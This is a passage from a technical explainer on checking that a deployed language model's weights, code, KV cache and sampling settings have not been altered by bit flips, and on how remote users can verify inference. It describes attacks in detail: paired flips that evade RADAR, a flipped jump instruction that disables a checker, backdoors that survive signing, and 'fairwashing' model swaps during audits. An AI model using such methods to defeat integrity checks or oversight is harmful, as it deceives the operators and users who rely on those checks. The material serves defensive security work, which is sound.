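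The value of ε also depends on the attacker. RADAR misses random damage to a group with probability 1/4, but it always misses a pair of flips chosen to leave the group's check value unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Rotated Robustness* found a single MSB flip that raised perplexity from 6.13 to about 428,000. RADAR would detect that flip if it were the only one, but an attacker who knew the weights, the algorithm and the deployed settings could add a second flip in the same group to keep the check value the same. With both flips, perplexity was still about 429,000. The same approach worked on two other language models.

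With SHA-256, ε is too small to measure. The claim relies on the assumption that nobody can find different bytes with the same digest.

### What the approval meant

A successful check shows that the bytes haven't changed since they were approved, but the approved model may have been bad. If someone plants a backdoor during training and the developer then signs the model, the backdoored weights become the reference and pass every later check. Finding the backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour or examining how the developer trained it.

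An old or wrong model can also have a valid signature. If a developer signs both a small and a large model, an operator can serve the small one in place of the large one and the signature check will still pass. The verifier therefore needs to know the expected model name and version as well as the developer's public key.

Approval is harder to define for models that keep learning after deployment. Abumandour and colleagues trained six networks for 50 further rounds while an attacker flipped up to four bits before each round. Training changed up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, so the original digests would no longer have matched. A system that automatically signed the new weights after each round would also approve any flips still present. The deployer should instead verify the weights before each update and compute the update on a machine the attacker can't reach.

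### Which components must work

The program that compares the digests is itself stored in memory. On Intel and AMD processors, the short instruction for "jump if equal" is the byte 74 in hexadecimal, and "jump if not equal" is 75, which differs only in the lowest bit. If an attacker flips this bit at the right place in the checking program, the program accepts altered weights and rejects clean ones. It helps to give the program a deliberately altered block from time to time and check that it raises an alarm. A separate device should monitor this alarm, because the flipped instruction may be in the code that reports it.

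The driver also has to be trustworthy, because it controls which physical memory a program reads. An attacker who can change the GPU's page tables, as in GPUBreach, could direct the checking program to a clean copy of the weights and the model to an altered one. The digests would then be correct for memory that the model doesn't use. The claim also depends on the keys and on keeping the reference digest where the attacker can't change it.

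### Bit flips in a shared KV cache

Even a check that covers all the weights does not cover a language model's KV cache, which also affects its answers. Serving software can share parts of this cache between users. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. If many requests begin with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), vLLM computes the blocks for that prompt once and lets every request read the same copy. One bit flip in a shared block can therefore change many answers.

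Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated such flips in software. They ran Qwen3-8B with a system prompt of about 103 tokens and had it always choose the most likely next token, so that repeated runs gave the same answers. They then flipped one bit of a randomly chosen number in the shared blocks and compared the new answers with the old ones. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bits of a BF16 number, including these:

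| Bit flipped | Requests whose answer changed | Trials with incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 19.8% | 0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 42.7% | 0 |
| Sign | 45.9% | 0 |
| Third-highest exponent bit | 56.9% | 24 |
| Highest exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 |

For 13 of the 16 bits, fewer than 1% of trials produced incoherent text, so a filter for garbled answers would miss nearly all of these faults. Requests with a different system prompt were unaffected in all 120 trials that tested this. In further runs on two models, the share of changed answers stayed about the same over the next 100 requests.

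A changed answer can still be correct. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how often a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For the highest fraction bit, they found:

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python programs | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
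| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The trivia figure falls to 47% when misspelled or reworded correct answers count as correct. On the reasoning task, nearly half of the wrong answers lacked a required closing tag, so a simple format check would catch them. Even without a flip, processing requests in different batches made 1.5% of the reasoning answers wrong. Most of the harm fell on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. On a fourth task, the system prompt told the model to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 flips, it refused but then made a medical claim. All of these failures involved the same two requests.

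Because harmful answers look like ordinary mistakes, Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached blocks instead of the answers. Their program computes a SHA-256 digest when a block is complete and checks it each time a new request reuses the block. If the digests differ, vLLM discards the block and computes it again. The program caught all 120 injected flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without a flip. Without the check, using an altered block for 10,000 reasoning requests that the model would otherwise answer correctly would make about 380 answers wrong. With the check and batches of 32 requests, about one answer would be wrong, because a flip just after a check can affect at most one batch.

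The guarantee for a cached block is weaker than for a weight, because nobody approved the block's contents in advance. The digest shows only that the block hasn't changed since the program hashed it. If the model computed the block from altered weights, or if a bit flipped before the program hashed it, the block will pass the check even though its values are wrong.

In the tests, the check had no measurable effect on speed, but the CPU and GPU shared memory. With a separate graphics card, the program would have to copy each 2.25 MiB block to the CPU. A 10,000-token system prompt has 625 blocks, or about 1.5 GB, so copying them at 25 GB/s would add 59 milliseconds to each request, plus hashing time. Hashing on the GPU would avoid the copy. SILK, the hardware scheme described earlier, also authenticates the KV cache.

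Nobody has yet shown a physical attack on a shared prompt block. The CacheTrap attack flipped a bit in the cache of a single request on an RTX A6000, but that cache exists only briefly. Yamamoto and Matsuura sent vLLM's maintainers a patch in April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

### Faults in the model's code

An attacker can also change what the model computes by altering its code instead of its weights, as GPUBreach did with NVIDIA's matrix library. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied 16 models that compilers had turned into machine code. In these programs, the network's structure is part of the code, while the weights are stored separately. On average, each program had 16,599 vulnerable bits in its code. On a machine with DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced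 accuracy to random guessing. The attacker needed to know only the network's structure, because many of the vulnerable bits were the same in programs with different weights.

Abumandour and colleagues also describe FrameFlip, an attack on a mathematical library that several programs can share. They point to BitShield as a defence for compiled models, but it doesn't cover models that run in general-purpose software such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or llama.cpp. They say these models make up a substantial share of deployments.

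A deployer can check code as well as weights. Program code, libraries and GPU kernels normally stay the same while a model runs, so SHA-256 works for them too. If the software compiles some code when it loads the model, the deployer has to hash the compiled code on a trusted machine, as with weights that the loader rearranges.

### Inputs and sampling settings

With correct weights and code, the answer still depends on what the model receives and how the program chooses each word. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe the usual procedure. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and a setting called the temperature, T, turns the scores into probabilities:

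pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

In one common method, the program then draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities in order and picks the first token at which the total exceeds that number. Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, and the random number is 0.7:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | second |
| 0.5 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | first |

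The weights, input and random number are the same in both rows, but the output differs. Someone who changes the temperature, random seed or system prompt can therefore change the answers without modifying the weights. A deployer can hash fixed items, such as the system prompt, tokenizer and allowed settings, along with the weights. If a setting varies between requests, the server has to record its value for each answer.

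### What a remote user can learn

A user who reaches a model over the internet can't see the operator's check. A dishonest operator could report that the digests matched without hashing anything, so the report is no evidence for a user who doubts the operator. The user could send a random number and ask for the hash of that number joined to the weights. A correct reply would show that the operator has the weights, but the operator could still use another model to answer questions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk, fairwashing, in which a provider switches from a biased model to an unbiased one during an audit.

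Hardware attestation replaces trust in the operator's word with trust in a chip and its manufacturer. It typically works as follows:

1. The user sends a new random number.
2. The chip hashes the software it has loaded, and that software hashes the weights.
3. The chip signs the random number, the digests and a public key for the connection, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The user verifies the signature, compares the digests with those of the expected software and model, and sends the prompt over that connection.

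The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. Tying the report to the connection stops the operator from sending the prompt to an unattested machine, as long as the attested software keeps the connection's private key secret. The main added work is hashing the weights, which should take less than a second for a 14 GB model on an A100. But the report describes the weights only as they were when the software hashed them, so detecting later changes requires repeated checks or authenticated memory. A flaw in the chip or the attested software can also make the report worthless.

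Another approach is for a trusted verifier to replay the computation. Rinberg and colleagues describe two methods for comparing the provider's run with the verifier's. TOPLOC compares values from the model's last hidden layer, and LOGIC compares token probabilities. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, typically at 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating them. Replaying a random 1% of answers would add roughly 0.1% to 0.3% to the total computation, but the verifier needs its own copy of the weights and hardware that can run them.

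TOPLOC and LOGIC show that a text is consistent with the model's calculations, but not that the model generated it. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and send the matching values. Token-DiFR makes this harder by using a random seed that the provider and verifier share, so the verifier can check which token the model should have produced at each step. It distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Quantizing a model changes most of its weights, so this result doesn't show how well the method would detect one or two bit flips. Like output tests, these methods allow for rounding differences between machines, so they miss faults with similarly small effects.

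A cryptographic proof of inference lets the user verify the result without the weights and without trusting the operator or its hardware. The operator commits to the weights by publishing a short value that it can't later match to different ones. For each answer, it proves that the committed weights and the user's input lead to that output. An accidental bit flip during the calculation would make the proof fail. Anchuri and colleagues report that the zkLLM system takes about 15 minutes to produce a proof for models of up to 13 billion weights. Rinberg and colleagues put the time for Llama-2 models at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Both are far too slow for a chat service. The proof covers only the steps that its designers include, so the user can't verify the choice of tokens unless they include that step.

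Anchuri and colleagues reduce the operator's proving time from minutes to milliseconds by having the user check only a small sample of the computation. The operator commits to every intermediate value with a hash tree. The user then picks a random output value and checks that it follows from the values and weights that feed into it. The user repeats the check on one of those values, chosen at random, and continues back to the original input. In their experiments, this always caught models that behaved very differently from the promised one.

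Small changes are much harder to catch this way. If one altered weight affects only one of a layer's 4,096 values, and each path picks one of those values at random, a path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching the affected value. The user would need about 19,000 paths for a 99% chance of detection. The protocol also reveals some of the operator's weights and intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues describe an alternative that uses two servers and assumes at least one is honest. If the servers' answers differ, this second protocol identifies the correct one in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

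### Two worked claims

Suppose an operator hashes the weights of a model split over four GPUs and wants to tell customers about the result. An overstated version would be:

"We verify our model cryptographically, so nobody has tampered with the answers you receive."

This gives no time, list of bytes or approving party. It also treats matching weights as proof of correct answers, although the operator didn't check the code, the KV cache or the inputs. A correctly worded version would be:

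"Between 14:00:00 and 14:00:05 UTC on October 5, 2026, our checking program read all 1,283 tensors listed in manifest version 8 from the memory of the four GPUs that run the model. Their SHA-256 digests matched those our release team signed on October 1. Altered bytes could have passed only if someone had found different data with the same digest. This result depends on the checking program, the GPU driver, the release team's signing key and the trusted copy of the manifest's digest. We did not check the inference code, the KV cache, the system prompt or the sampling settings. A match also does not show that version 8 is free of backdoors. We ran this check ourselves and have no independent evidence of the result."
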